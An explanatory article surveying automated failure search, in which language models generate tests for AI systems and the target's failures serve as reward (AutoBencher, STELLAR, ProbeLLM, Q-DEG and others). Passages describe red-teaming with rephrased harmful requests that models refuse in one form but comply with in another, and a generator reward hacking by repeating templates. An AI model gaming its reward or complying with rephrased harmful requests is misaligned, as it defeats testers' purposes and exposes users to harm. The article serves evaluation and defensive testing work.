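# Searching for AI Failures with Language Models: Using a Target Model's Performance on Generated Tests as the Reward

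## How the search loop works

In automated failure search, a language model writes tests for an AI system, and the results shape the tests it writes next. The system under test can be a chatbot, a model that answers questions about images, a robot controller or a conventional algorithm. Developers use the method because writing tests by hand is slow and people tend to look for failures where they already expect them. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* that human testers of image models favour conspicuous objects and overlook small details. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and many used target models that were small or have since been replaced, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

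### The parts of the loop

The *target model* is the AI system under test, and it does not change during the search. The *generator* is the language model that writes the tests. Each question, instruction or problem instance it writes is a *candidate input*, and many candidates come with a *reference answer*, the answer recorded as correct. A *verifier*, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the candidate is valid (well formed, answerable and a fair test of the task) and whether the target failed on it. Each candidate receives a *fitness score*, which is higher when the target does worse. When designers use this score to steer or train the generator, it is called the *reward*, and they often add bonuses and penalties to it.

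Jain and colleagues used vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text, as the generator, target and verifier. In each round, the generator receives a photograph and writes two questions about it, and the target answers them. The verifier, a larger model, then checks that each question is grammatical, stands on its own, requires the image, and has one unambiguous answer. It also judges the target's reply. A question earns a positive reward only if it meets all four criteria and the target got it wrong, while the generator receives a penalty for an invalid question. A training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the generator's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and the updated generator receives the next photographs.

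A search can use feedback to change the instructions given to the language model that writes the tests, without training that model. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested in-car assistants that recommend restaurants and other venues. Their system describes each request as a list of features, such as venue type, cuisine, minimum rating, politeness and misspellings, and a language model turns the list into a sentence. The search keeps the lists that scored well and recombines them, so that "restaurant, Italian, rating 4" and "bar, German, rating 5" might exchange cuisines.

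### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the target model answers arithmetic questions and the generator covers addition, percentages and time conversions. In the first round, the generator writes 31 questions. The verifier discards one, "How many minutes are there in a month?", because months differ in length. That leaves ten questions per topic. A wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0, so a topic's average fitness score is its *failure rate*, the share of valid inputs on which the target fails. For the second round, the search divides 30 new questions among the topics in proportion to their failure rates.

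| Topic | Correct in round 1 | Failure rate | Questions in round 2 | Expected failures in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9 of 10 | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Percentages | 7 of 10 | 30% | 9 | 2.7 |
| Time | 4 of 10 | 60% | 18 | 10.8 |
| All | 20 of 30 | 33% | 30 | 13.8 |

The first round found ten failures. The second should find about fourteen for the same number of questions, provided the first-round rates hold up.

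Putting all 30 questions into time conversions would raise the expected number to 18. But that estimate rests on only ten questions, and a topic with a true failure rate of 30% produces six or more failures in ten about one time in twenty. A search that commits to a topic after one round never corrects for such a chance result. Most searches therefore keep asking some questions on topics that look less promising.

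*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, does this with a standard rule called UCB1, which picks the topic with the highest value of *f* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*). Here *f* is the topic's average score so far, *n* is the number of questions spent on it, and *N* is the number spent on all topics. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a topic receives more questions. In the toy example, if the target kept failing 60% of time conversions, UCB1 would spend the next fourteen questions on that topic and then return to percentages for the fifteenth. ProEval then shows the generator some questions that the target will probably get wrong and tells it to carry their difficulty over to the chosen topic.

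### Failure cases and failure modes

A *failure case* is one valid input on which the target gives a wrong or unacceptable result. A *failure mode* is a recurring pattern of failure cases with a common cause. Suppose that in four of the six failures on time questions, the target read 2.25 hours as 2 hours and 25 minutes, and in the other two it lost track of intervals that run past midnight. Those are six failure cases and two failure modes. A failure mode is also different from a topic, because the same misreading of decimals could cause a failure on a percentage question about working hours.

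*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds its search around this distinction. Grouping failed questions by their wording mostly sorts them by topic, so *PROBELLM* uses a language model to describe what went wrong in each case, adds the description to the question, and groups the failures by the similarity of the combined text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about 240 failures from existing benchmarks fell into 4 groups, while about the same number from *PROBELLM*'s search fell into 19. This suggests that the search finds more varied failures. But part of the difference may arise because one of the search's two modes writes small variations on a question the model has already failed, which would tend to produce small, tight groups.

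A developer who knows that the target misreads decimal hours can look for the cause and test a repair on questions the search didn't use, rather than only correcting one wrong answer.

### Fixed benchmarks and tests that ignore the responses

The usual way to test a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, with reference answers, that every model receives in the same form. Benchmarks are good for comparing models, but Sorokin and colleagues point out that the questions may leak into a model's training data and that no fixed set can cover what users will type. Testing every combination of features is also slow. Eight features with five possible values each give 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each.

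An adaptive search can find more failures, but its failure rates can't be compared directly because the questions change. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the same 3-billion-parameter target failed on 32.20% of valid questions from an untrained generator and 47.58% from a trained one, although both generators used the same collection of photographs. The rate rose because the trained generator produced questions that were harder for the target. A failure rate from a search therefore depends on both the target and the generator, and does not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

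Software can also write new tests without considering how the target answered earlier ones, an approach that falls between a benchmark and a search loop. In the notation of Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM paper, an adaptive search draws its next input from a distribution π(· | *H*), where *H* is the record of all inputs so far and whether the target failed on each. Without *H*, the search becomes blind generation, which Jain and colleagues call "open-loop".

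Blind generation can be useful. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) derived tests from the safety claims developers make about their own models. They collected 56 claims from the system cards (the reports that accompany a release) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test 29 of these claims, and an existing benchmark of harmful requests had suitable prompts for 17. The researchers used rewriting rules to turn 97 of the benchmark's prompts into 1,836 variants. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them.

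Because the tests start from the claims, the study can report that 12 testable claims had no test. A search for the highest failure rate would not reveal this. The 293 false alarms did limited damage because they stayed in a list until a reviewer removed them. If a search loop had used the same classifiers as its verifier, those false alarms would have counted as successes, and the generator would have shifted towards producing more of them.

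The benefit of feedback depends on the target and the task. The ProEval experiments tested GPT-5 on generated questions modelled on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the questions when topics guided the generator, compared with 5.1% when the same generator had no guidance. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 33.0% with guidance and 30.3% without, although the unguided questions were much more similar to one another. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20.7% with guidance and 7.3% without.

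### Origins

The loop is older than language models. Search-based software testing generates inputs for ordinary programs by optimising a score. In *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, Cohen traces the method to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976. They ran a program, measured how close the run came to following a chosen path through the code, and adjusted the input to bring the next run closer.

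*Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) illustrates the field's methods with a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. To reach the code for equilateral triangles, a tester needs three equal numbers. If the tester draws three whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. The search is far easier with a measure of how close each input is to the goal. For the condition *a* = *b*, this distance is |*a* − *b*|, which is 50 for 40 and 90 but 1 for 40 and 41, so a search can approach the goal step by step. The tester still has to determine what the program should output for the inputs the search finds. Cohen lists this "oracle problem" among the field's main challenges, and in failure search it becomes the problem of building a good verifier.

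Other researchers had people write the tests instead of a model. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find a model's "unknown unknowns", errors nobody had thought to look for, with larger rewards for larger errors. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators wrote sentences to fool models that judge whether one statement follows from another. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a public web platform for this practice, where other people check the examples that fool the model. They also report that fooling the models was getting harder, with fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers producing a confirmed error in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. Language models could write far more attempts than people could, and in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write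 the questions and a classifier judge the target's replies.

### What the score leaves out

People who run a search want failures that are real, varied and important, but the loop maximises only a number. *FuzzingRL* (2026) trains a generator to write questions about images. In its central formula, labelled "proxy for failure rate", the generator is trained to maximise the expected value of a judgement of −1, 0 or 1.

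In the arithmetic example, the generator could bring the failure rate close to 100% by asking about decimal hours thirty times with different figures. Every failure would be genuine, but the developers would learn nothing new after the first round. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the two parts of the reward that favour variety. The failure rate rose from 47.58% to 66.70%, but the questions followed a few templates, such as those that begin "How many", and the number of distinct skills they tested dropped from 126 to 108. Raising a score in a way that does not serve its purpose is known as *reward hacking*.

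One remedy is to make the score reflect more of the search's purpose. The ProbeLLM paper proposes scoring a set of failures as Σ min(*n*ₖ, *m*), where *n*ₖ is the number of failures in mode *k* and *m* is a cap. With a cap of five, thirty failures on decimal hours, a single mode, score 5, while twelve failures spread evenly over four modes score 12. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this score is hard to optimise directly, and they use it to guide the design of their search. A loop must collect and group failures before it can count modes, and the count is only as reliable as the verifier that accepted those failures. The formula also doesn't account for importance, so a mode that would corrupt a payroll counts the same as one that appears only in contrived puzzles.

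## How a language model generates candidate inputs

A generator can write a finished test or something that a later step turns into tests, such as a topic, a list of features or a short program. This choice determines what the search compares and changes. The table shows five ways to express a test of decimal hours, the target model's weakness in the arithmetic example.

| Form | What the generator produces |
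|---|---|
| Question written directly | "A shift lasts 2.25 hours. How many minutes is that?" |
| Edit of an earlier case | The same question with 3.4 hours instead of 2.25 |
| Topic description | "Converting decimal hours to minutes", from which a model then writes ten questions |
| List of features | Task: conversion; number format: decimal; tone: casual; typing errors: one |
| Program | A script that picks a random decimal number of hours and prints a question with its answer |

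### What each form makes easy or hard to find

Having the generator write questions directly takes the least preparation and allows questions about anything it can put into words. But a model asked for hard questions tends to write ordinary ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) asked a model for questions at several levels of difficulty and found little difference between the levels. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) gave GPT-4o examples of challenging questions about documents and asked for more. Three leading models of the time answered between 73% and 81% of the new questions correctly. A single question is also weak evidence, since a wrong answer may reflect a gap in the target's knowledge or a one-off mistake.

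An edit starts from a case with a known result. If the target failed the original, small changes show how far the failure extends, which is the purpose of the local mode in the ProbeLLM search by Huang and colleagues. Rewording a question also keeps the old reference answer valid. Making a question harder requires a new answer, which can introduce errors. When Patel and colleagues had a model rewrite school mathematics problems into more complex ones, they found that 34 of 100 had ambiguous wording, a wrong answer or some other flaw. The rewritten problems also weren't very hard, and the same three models solved more than 80% of them. Edits stay close to their starting points, so a search that only edits is unlikely to reach kinds of questions that don't resemble any of its early cases.

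A topic description covers many questions, so the search can measure the target's failure rate across them instead of relying on one answer. This makes it easy to find a gap that can be named as a topic, such as a historical period the target knows little about. Searching by topic works poorly for failures that depend on a question's wording, because averaging results across the topic hides them.

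Generating inputs from a list of features can show that a target model handles slang and misspellings separately but fails when a request contains both. However, this method cannot reveal a weakness that depends on a feature nobody listed.

Programs are a good way to generate tests made of numbers, such as item sizes for a packing algorithm, because a few lines of code can express a regular pattern that a search over individual numbers would probably miss. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) and *ACEvo* (2025) use language models to rewrite such programs.

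### Searching over topics: AutoBencher

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, introduced the search over topics. The user names a broad subject, such as history, and the system looks for a topic within it on which models do badly. Each round has five steps:

1. The generator, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, proposes five topics, such as "important events in World War II". Its instructions ask for topics on which the target will score poorly.
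2. A filter keeps the salient topics, meaning those important enough to be worth testing. In history, economics and science, a topic passes if its Wikipedia article has more than 500,000 views. In mathematics, the researchers decided by hand.
3. The generator writes 50 questions with reference answers for each remaining topic, using help that the target lacks.
4. The target answers the questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares its replies with the reference answers.
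5. The system adds each topic and the target's accuracy on it to a running list, and the generator sees this list when it proposes the next five topics.

After one round, the list might show an accuracy of 0.9 for events in World War II, 0.93 for key figures of the Industrial Revolution and 0.7 for the history of science. The generator can then propose topics closer to the history of science.

The targets in these rounds are fairly weak models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. After eight rounds, a larger group of 17 models answers the questions. The system then picks one topic using a score that combines the topic's difficulty, how well it separates the models, and how much it changes their usual ranking. The generator writes 300 to 500 questions on that topic, so the final result depends less on chance.

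A run used about 750,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost about $15. Writing questions took roughly three quarters of the tokens. Proposing topics, the step that learns from earlier results, took only 43,000.

The help the generator gets in step 3 depends on the subject. For history, economics and science, the system retrieves Wikipedia articles, and the generator takes both the question and the answer from them. The target sees only the question. For mathematics, the generator writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output becomes the reference answer, while the target must answer without running code. For tests in other languages, the generator writes in English, where models tend to reason better, and a translation system converts the result.

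Li and colleagues also ran the search on harmful requests. The generator needed no help determining the correct response, which is always to refuse. The tested models complied with 39% of the generated requests on average, compared with 28% of those in HarmBench, an existing set of harmful requests.

To find out how much the running list contributes, Li and colleagues removed it and asked the generator for important, difficult and varied topics. The system still chose the highest-scoring topic at the end. In a separate study, they gave crowd workers the topics AutoBencher had found and access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write challenging questions. The table gives the difficulty of each set, defined as the error rate of the best model.

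| Source of the questions | History | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-made tests | 0.103 | 0.056 |
| AutoBencher without feedback | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| AutoBencher with feedback | 0.440 | 0.321 |
| Crowd workers writing on AutoBencher's topics | 0.269 | 0.130 |

Feedback raised the best model's error rate by 18 percentage points in history and by about 12 in economics. Some of the gap between AutoBencher and the existing tests probably comes from the question format, because those tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, while AutoBencher's questions require the model to supply the answer.

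The crowd workers' results suggest that the topics are harder than ordinary exam subjects. But their questions were much easier than AutoBencher's on the same topics, so a good deal of the difficulty came from how the generator wrote the questions. Some of that difficulty may be unfair. In economics, the search selected Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. One question asks what major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production, and the reference answer is that it reduced the manpower a factory needed. A model that answered with lower prices or faster output could be marked wrong, even though those answers are reasonable. Human checkers found errors in only about 5% of the reference answers, but they compared each answer with the Wikipedia article, which would not reveal that a question has several good answers.

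Even so, the search found differences between models that ordinary tests had missed. Google's Gemini Pro scored 48% on the Fordism questions, below the much smaller Mistral 7B at 57%, although Gemini Pro was well ahead on the economics questions in MMLU. When Li and colleagues repeated the search with more randomness in the generator, the search selected trade disputes over rare-earth elements instead, with a similar difficulty of 0.301. A single run therefore finds only one of several hard topics, not all of a model's weaknesses.

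### Searching over features: STELLAR

For a voice assistant, how a user phrases a request can matter as much as its topic. In STELLAR, Sorokin and colleagues divide the features of a request into three groups. Content features describe what the user wants, including the type of venue, its rating, and whether it has parking. Style features include politeness, slang, and how indirectly the user asks. Perturbation features damage the sentence in ways common in speech, by deleting words, adding fillers such as "hm", or replacing a word with one that sounds like it, as speech recognition software sometimes does. For the navigation tests, 13 features gave more than 11 million combinations.

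The search begins with 20 random lists of features. Fixed rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a hospital. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in the navigation tests) then turns each list into a request of at most 12 words. It also receives explanations of the style terms and ten sample requests. For example, a polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 became "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The assistant replies to the request, and the system scores the reply.

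The next lists come from an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm draws a few lists at random and makes the best one a parent, then repeats this to get more parents. It swaps some features between pairs of parents and then makes small random changes, which might turn a request for an Italian restaurant into one for a French bakery. The system discards requests that are nearly identical to others, keeps the 20 best lists, and repeats the process for two hours for the safety tests and three for navigation.

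The search operates on the lists, so it works only if the sentences reflect them. If a list calls for slang and the model leaves it out, the search will wrongly attribute the result to slang. Two experts who had not worked on STELLAR reviewed 50 navigation requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average.

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random sampling and with a method that covers combinations of four features at a time. In the safety tests, which used harmful requests, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier system that works through combinations of features without feedback. Across six language models, the failure rate in the safety tests was on average 2.2 times as high with STELLAR as with the best alternative. The rate with STELLAR ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B. In the navigation tests, the failure rate with STELLAR was on average 2.5 times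 as high as with the alternatives, and the lowest was 24%, again for GPT-5-Chat.

These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies and agreed only moderately well with human labels in the navigation tests. The same model judged the replies for every method, but only STELLAR used the scores to choose further tests, so errors in judging may have inflated STELLAR's results more than the others'.

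One of the navigation systems was an in-car assistant from BMW, which finds venues through online services. The researchers sorted its failures into nine types. In one, the assistant replied in German to an English request because it contained the word "Schau", which sounds like "show". In another, the assistant exposed an internal technical message by telling the user to apply the filter "payment:card". An expert with seven years of experience in testing such systems considered all nine types realistic. Earlier testing had not found two of them, the technical messages and a failure in which the assistant took a garbled word to be part of a venue's name.

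STELLAR accounted for 83% of the failures involving venue names and 60% of the technical messages, which the researchers see as evidence that it is especially good at finding uncommon failures. The 60% figure is weak evidence, because if STELLAR finds 2.5 times as many failures as each of two other methods, it will account for about 56% of any type even if it is no better at finding that type than other types. The result for venue names is well above that level and fits the design, since a search that deliberately damages words should find more failures caused by damaged words.

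The nine types also show how much the search depends on the choice of features. It could find the German reply only because the features included words that sound alike. The search can also keep returning to the same area within the chosen features. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that STELLAR exposes only a narrow set of failure modes.

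### Questions the generator could not answer itself

Writing a hard question with a reference answer takes special knowledge, unlike writing a request for a restaurant, and this seems to limit the method. Patel and colleagues point out that if a model writes a problem and then solves it to obtain the answer, the problem is by definition one that the model can solve. Such a generator could test weaker models but would be of little use for testing equally capable ones. Several methods get around this limit, all by making the answer easier for the generator to find than for the target.

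The simplest way to generate difficult questions is to give the generator information that the target does not have. Li and colleagues tested this by running AutoBencher on economics without the Wikipedia articles it normally gives the generator. The difficulty fell from 0.321 to 0.0 because the best models answered every question correctly, and the median model scored 95%. Without the articles, the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote questions about facts that other models had also learned.

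The advantage can exist even when the generator and the target are the same model. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), one model writes a question and answer from a web document, then answers the question without the document. Training improves both skills. To measure the question writing separately, the researchers gave a fixed early copy of the model questions from later versions, and its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. *SCOPE* (2026) shows what a generator can learn from such training. For example, its generator first asked which hurricane the cargo ship El Faro was near when it sank and how many of the crew died, which a single document could answer. Two rounds later, it asked whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure. Answering that requires the investigation's findings, which the generator had looked up but did not mention in the question.

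Another approach starts with a problem whose answer is known and makes it harder. In the mathematics version of Patel and colleagues' method, the generator receives a school problem whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. It adds that Jill has three times as many and changes the question to how many Jill has. The generator needs only one multiplication to get the new answer, 12, but the solver must first work out how many pens Jack has, because the problem never states it. The generator repeats this to build chains of up to eight steps, and the target has to get the whole chain right. Each step is easy to write and check. Two other models solve it on its own, and the system discards it if either gets a different answer from the generator's.

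GPT-4o-mini wrote these chained problems and solved only 48.4% of them. That score overstates the model's ability to write problems it can't solve, because the researchers had already removed about three quarters of the ones it could solve. The rewritten problems are a better comparison because they went through the same filter. GPT-4o solved 88.9% of the rewritten problems and 59.8% of the chained ones.

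The same principle works for documents and code. For questions about documents, GPT-4o wrote the answer first and then spread its parts across several long texts, along with similar but irrelevant material. It later answered 55.3% of these questions correctly, though it had produced everything in them.

Some tasks are easier in one direction than the other. Multiplying 79 by 83 to get 6,557 is quicker than finding the two factors of 6,557, and the difference becomes much larger with larger primes. Li and colleagues give the example of web browsing, where coming across a fact is easier than finding it on request. They also suggest giving the generator more computing time than the target. *CoDiQ* (2026) supports this suggestion, since most models wrote harder questions when its instructions led them to reason for longer first.

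These methods are necessary because difficulty alone is easy to achieve. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ask-E* that any model will fail if asked to guess a number between one and a million. They therefore require the generator to write a mathematics question that exactly one of two given models answers correctly. The generator can first put four trial questions to both models and see their responses. The researchers used 190 pairs of models and gave each generator ten attempts per pair.

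The best of five generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of its attempts, and the weakest in 25.2%. The less successful generators wrote more questions that were too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst when both models in a pair were strong, and its questions for those pairs also tended to be too easy. A failure search is less demanding because it needs only a valid question that one target gets wrong. But the pattern suggests that a generator working from its own knowledge has the most trouble with strong targets, the ones developers most need to test.

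When the generator has no outside source of answers, reference answers become less reliable as questions get harder. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model writes mathematics questions and another answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the reference. The researchers used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each of three stages of training. The questions became harder, with one fixed model's accuracy falling from 59% to 47%, while the share of correct reference answers dropped from 79% to 63%. R-Zero is designed to train models, but if a failure search used its reference answers, a target that answered correctly would appear to have failed wherever the reference was wrong, which was the case for more than a third of the questions by the last stage.

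Outside help does not always give the generator an advantage over the target. Li and colleagues could not reliably test languages with little written material, because the translation system also handled them poorly. The advantage also depends on what the target is allowed to use. AutoBencher's targets answered without using Wikipedia or Python or writing out their reasoning. An assistant that can search the web and run code could look up the same articles and do the same calculations, so a generator testing it would need private documents or problems built by starting from a known answer.

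## How the target's performance becomes a score

The search compares candidate inputs using a score computed from the target's response to each one. The choice of scoring formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

### Scoring a single input

The simplest score is pass or fail. Jain and colleagues build their reward around *V*(1 − *C*), where *V* is 1 for a valid question and *C* is 1 for a correct answer. On its own, this formula gives 0 both to a faulty question and to a good question that the target answers correctly. *FuzzingRL* separates these cases, assigning −1 to an unanswerable question, 0 to a correct answer and 1 to an incorrect one. GPT-4o judges each case five times and gives a confidence score each time. The system accepts the majority verdict if at least four judgements agree, each with a confidence of at least 0.90. Otherwise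 a person decides. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 88% of the cases that met this threshold and 61% of the rest.

A target can also pass an input on one run and fail it on another, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. To estimate the failure rate, we can run the input *k* times and divide the number of failures by *k*. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). If the target fails half the time, the standard error is 0.25 with four runs and 0.05 with a hundred.

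A pass-or-fail score also doesn't measure how bad a reply is. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with parking, and the assistant suggests an Italian restaurant without parking. A judge model that grades replies from 0 to 1 might give this reply 0.7 and a suggestion of a petrol station 0. With a fitness score of 1 minus the average grade, the two replies score 0.3 and 1, which shows that one input came closer to causing a complete failure. But mild shortcomings add up. Ten replies that each score 0.3 count as much as three complete failures, although a developer might not call any of the ten a failure.

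Optimisation algorithms have a more natural graded score, because every solution has a cost. Nikoleit and colleagues use the ratio

*R* = cost of the algorithm's solution / cost of the best possible solution.

One of their targets was Best-Fit, a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible. It puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that still has room. For example, five items of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 fit exactly into two bins of size 6. If the first two items to arrive have different sizes, Best-Fit puts them together, which leaves one unit of space that no other item can fill, so it needs three bins. This happens in six of the ten possible orders, and the other four need only two bins. The average is 2.6 bins, so *R* = 1.3. The researchers' general version has *m* items of size *m* + 1 and *m* + 1 items of size *m*, in bins of size *m*(*m* + 1). As *m* grows, *R* approaches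 1.5, while the previous best result was 1.3.

During the search, the researchers shuffled each instance's items 10,000 times and averaged the results. The best instance from the language model's programs scored 1.497, and the best from a search that adjusted item sizes directly scored 1.478. Each instance fits into two bins, and Best-Fit never needs more than three, so it used a third bin in 99.4% of orders for the first instance and 95.6% for the second. With only four shuffles, the two instances would tie at exactly 1.5 about four times in five.

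A ratio can also measure how severe a failure is when the severity has no natural upper limit. Another target was a knapsack algorithm that builds a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit, adding one item at a time. It wastes work when an intermediate list is much longer than the final one, so the score was the length of the longest intermediate list divided by the length of the final list. The direct search over numbers reached 1.93 and the language model's programs reached 646.92, but a pass-or-fail test for any ratio above 1 would have scored them the same.

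Ratios require the value of the best solution, which can be slow to compute. *ACEvo* allows the value of the best known solution to be used instead. If a better solution exists, the ratio understates the algorithm's failure, which is a safer error than reporting a failure that didn't happen.

### Scoring an input on a group of models

Developers may also want tests that reveal differences among many models. In AutoBencher, the search over topics, Li and colleagues start with a list *v* of the models' accuracies on a topic's questions and compute three quantities:

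- Difficulty = 1 − max(*v*), the error rate of the best model.
- Separability = mean(|*v* − mean(*v*)|), the average distance of the accuracies from their mean.
- Novelty = 1 − rank correlation(*v*, *v̂*), where *v̂* holds the accuracies that a linear regression predicts from the models' results on earlier tests.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The best model misses 10% of the questions, so difficulty is 0.1. The mean accuracy is 0.7 and the distances from it are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so separability is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. If the regression predicted the same order of models, the rank correlation would be 1 and novelty would be 0. If it swapped the top two, the correlation would be 0.5 by Spearman's measure, and novelty would also be 0.5. The regression needs many more models than there are earlier tests. With three models and two earlier tests, it could usually fit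 any accuracies exactly, and every topic would appear to have no novelty.

AutoBencher chooses the topic with the highest value of

novelty + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × separability,

with *β*₁ = 1 and *β*₂ = 10. Li and colleagues chose these weights to give the three terms similar sizes. In history they do, as the table shows. The last column applies the weights to the study's reported values.

| History questions | Novelty | Difficulty | Separability | Weighted sum |
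|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-made tests | 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.46 |
| AutoBencher without feedback | 0.24 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.87 |
| AutoBencher with feedback | 0.39 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 1.25 |

Separability makes up more of the score when accuracies are more spread out. The three-model example scores 0 + 0.1 + 1.33 = 1.43, more than AutoBencher's history questions, even though its best model answers 90% of the questions correctly and its models rank as expected. In mathematics, separability contributed 1.22 of the 2.57 total. Weights that suit one subject can therefore let a single term dominate in another.

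A topic must pass the salience filter first, and importance isn't added to the sum, so high difficulty can't make up for low importance. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues use a simpler score, the average share of requests that models fail to refuse. Averaging across models can give a very different result from using only the highest accuracy, as the difficulty score does. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average failure rate is 0.3, but the difficulty is 0.1.

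Novelty and separability require results from every model, so they affect only AutoBencher's final choice of topic. AutoBencher can choose a novel topic only if its search for low-accuracy topics happened to find one.

Separability also partly protects against faulty questions. If a reference answer is wrong, every good model will appear to fail, so difficulty will be near 1 and separability near 0. A question that some models answer correctly is more likely to be sound.

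### Why more failure is not always better

A search that rewards failure alone can drift towards impossible tests. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the score to prevent this. Its method, Q-DEG, tests models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A numerical optimiser, rather than a language model, proposes each test by setting 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, such as the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. The robot attempts each task *k* = 4 times.

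The score is the share of the robot model's four attempts that fail, except that it is 0 if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues wanted to retrain the model on its own successful attempts, and a scene without any successes provides none. A success also shows that the task is possible.

The effect on the search follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true failure rate in a scene, and assume that the attempts are independent. The expected share of failures is *p*. All *k* attempts fail with probability *p*ᵏ, and in that case the rule replaces a score of 1 with 0. The expected score is therefore

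*E* = *p* − *p*ᵏ.

For *k* = 4, the slope is 1 − 4*p*³, which is zero at *p* = (1/4)^(1/3), or about 0.63. In general, the peak is at *k*^(−1/(*k*−1)), so it moves towards 1 as the number of attempts grows. With ten attempts it is at about 0.77.

| True failure rate *p* | Expected score, 4 attempts | Expected score, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
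| 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With four attempts, a scene where the robot nearly always fails has a lower expected score than one where it fails a fifth of the time. The rule steers the search towards scenes that are hard but possible.

One of the study's comparisons shows why the failure rate had to be modified. The researchers sampled scenes evenly across the range of valid settings, without any search, and gave each of three robot models 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 scenes. They then counted the scenes in which a model both failed and succeeded at least once. The average was 179 for the strongest model, 29 for the second and 0 for the third, because the models failed consistently in such unusual scenes. An unmodified failure rate would have given the highest scores to scenes where a model always failed.

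The rule has a drawback for anyone who wants to find failures rather than collect training data. If a robot always fails to pick up a bowl when the light comes from the left, the scene scores 0, even though the robot's developers would want to know about the failure. Even a scene with a true failure rate of 90% scores 0 about two times in three. Under this rule, only the target's own success counts as proof that a task is possible. A tester with other evidence, such as a checked reference answer or a second system that succeeds, doesn't need to discard total failures.

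### Rewards for generating training problems

Much of the work on these scores comes from a related field, in which one model writes problems to train another, the solver. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) has the solver attempt each problem several times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the problem writer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate. If all succeed or all fail, the reward is 0, on the reasoning that a solver learns little from a problem it always or never solves.

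This is the same function as Q-DEG's score, since 1 − *s* is the failure rate and a problem with no failures would score 0 anyway. Among problems that the solver sometimes gets right, those it solves only once earn the highest reward, although Zhao and colleagues describe the function as favouring moderate difficulty.

The solve rate shows whether the solver is right only if something outside the solver supplies the correct answer. In *Absolute Zero*, the problems concern short programs, and running the code gives the answer. *R-Zero*, which takes the solver's commonest answer as the reference, has no such check. Its reward is

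1 − 2|*p*₁ − 1/2|,

where *p*₁ is the share of replies that give the commonest answer. The reward is 1 when half the replies agree and 0 when they all do.

This formula measures disagreement, because it does not include the correct answer. In the decimal-hours example, 2.25 hours is 135 minutes, but a model that reads .25 as 25 minutes answers 145.

| Ten replies | Failure rate | 1 − *s*, with 0 if all fail | Disagreement reward |
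|---|---|---|---|
| 135 ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135 five times, 145 five times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 135 once, 145 nine times | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 145 ten times | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a mistake the model makes every time. This is the most useful discovery for a tester, but both training rewards score it 0. The disagreement reward can also be high for bad questions. The question about the minutes in a month would earn the full reward if the model assumed 30 days in half of its replies and 31 in the other half.

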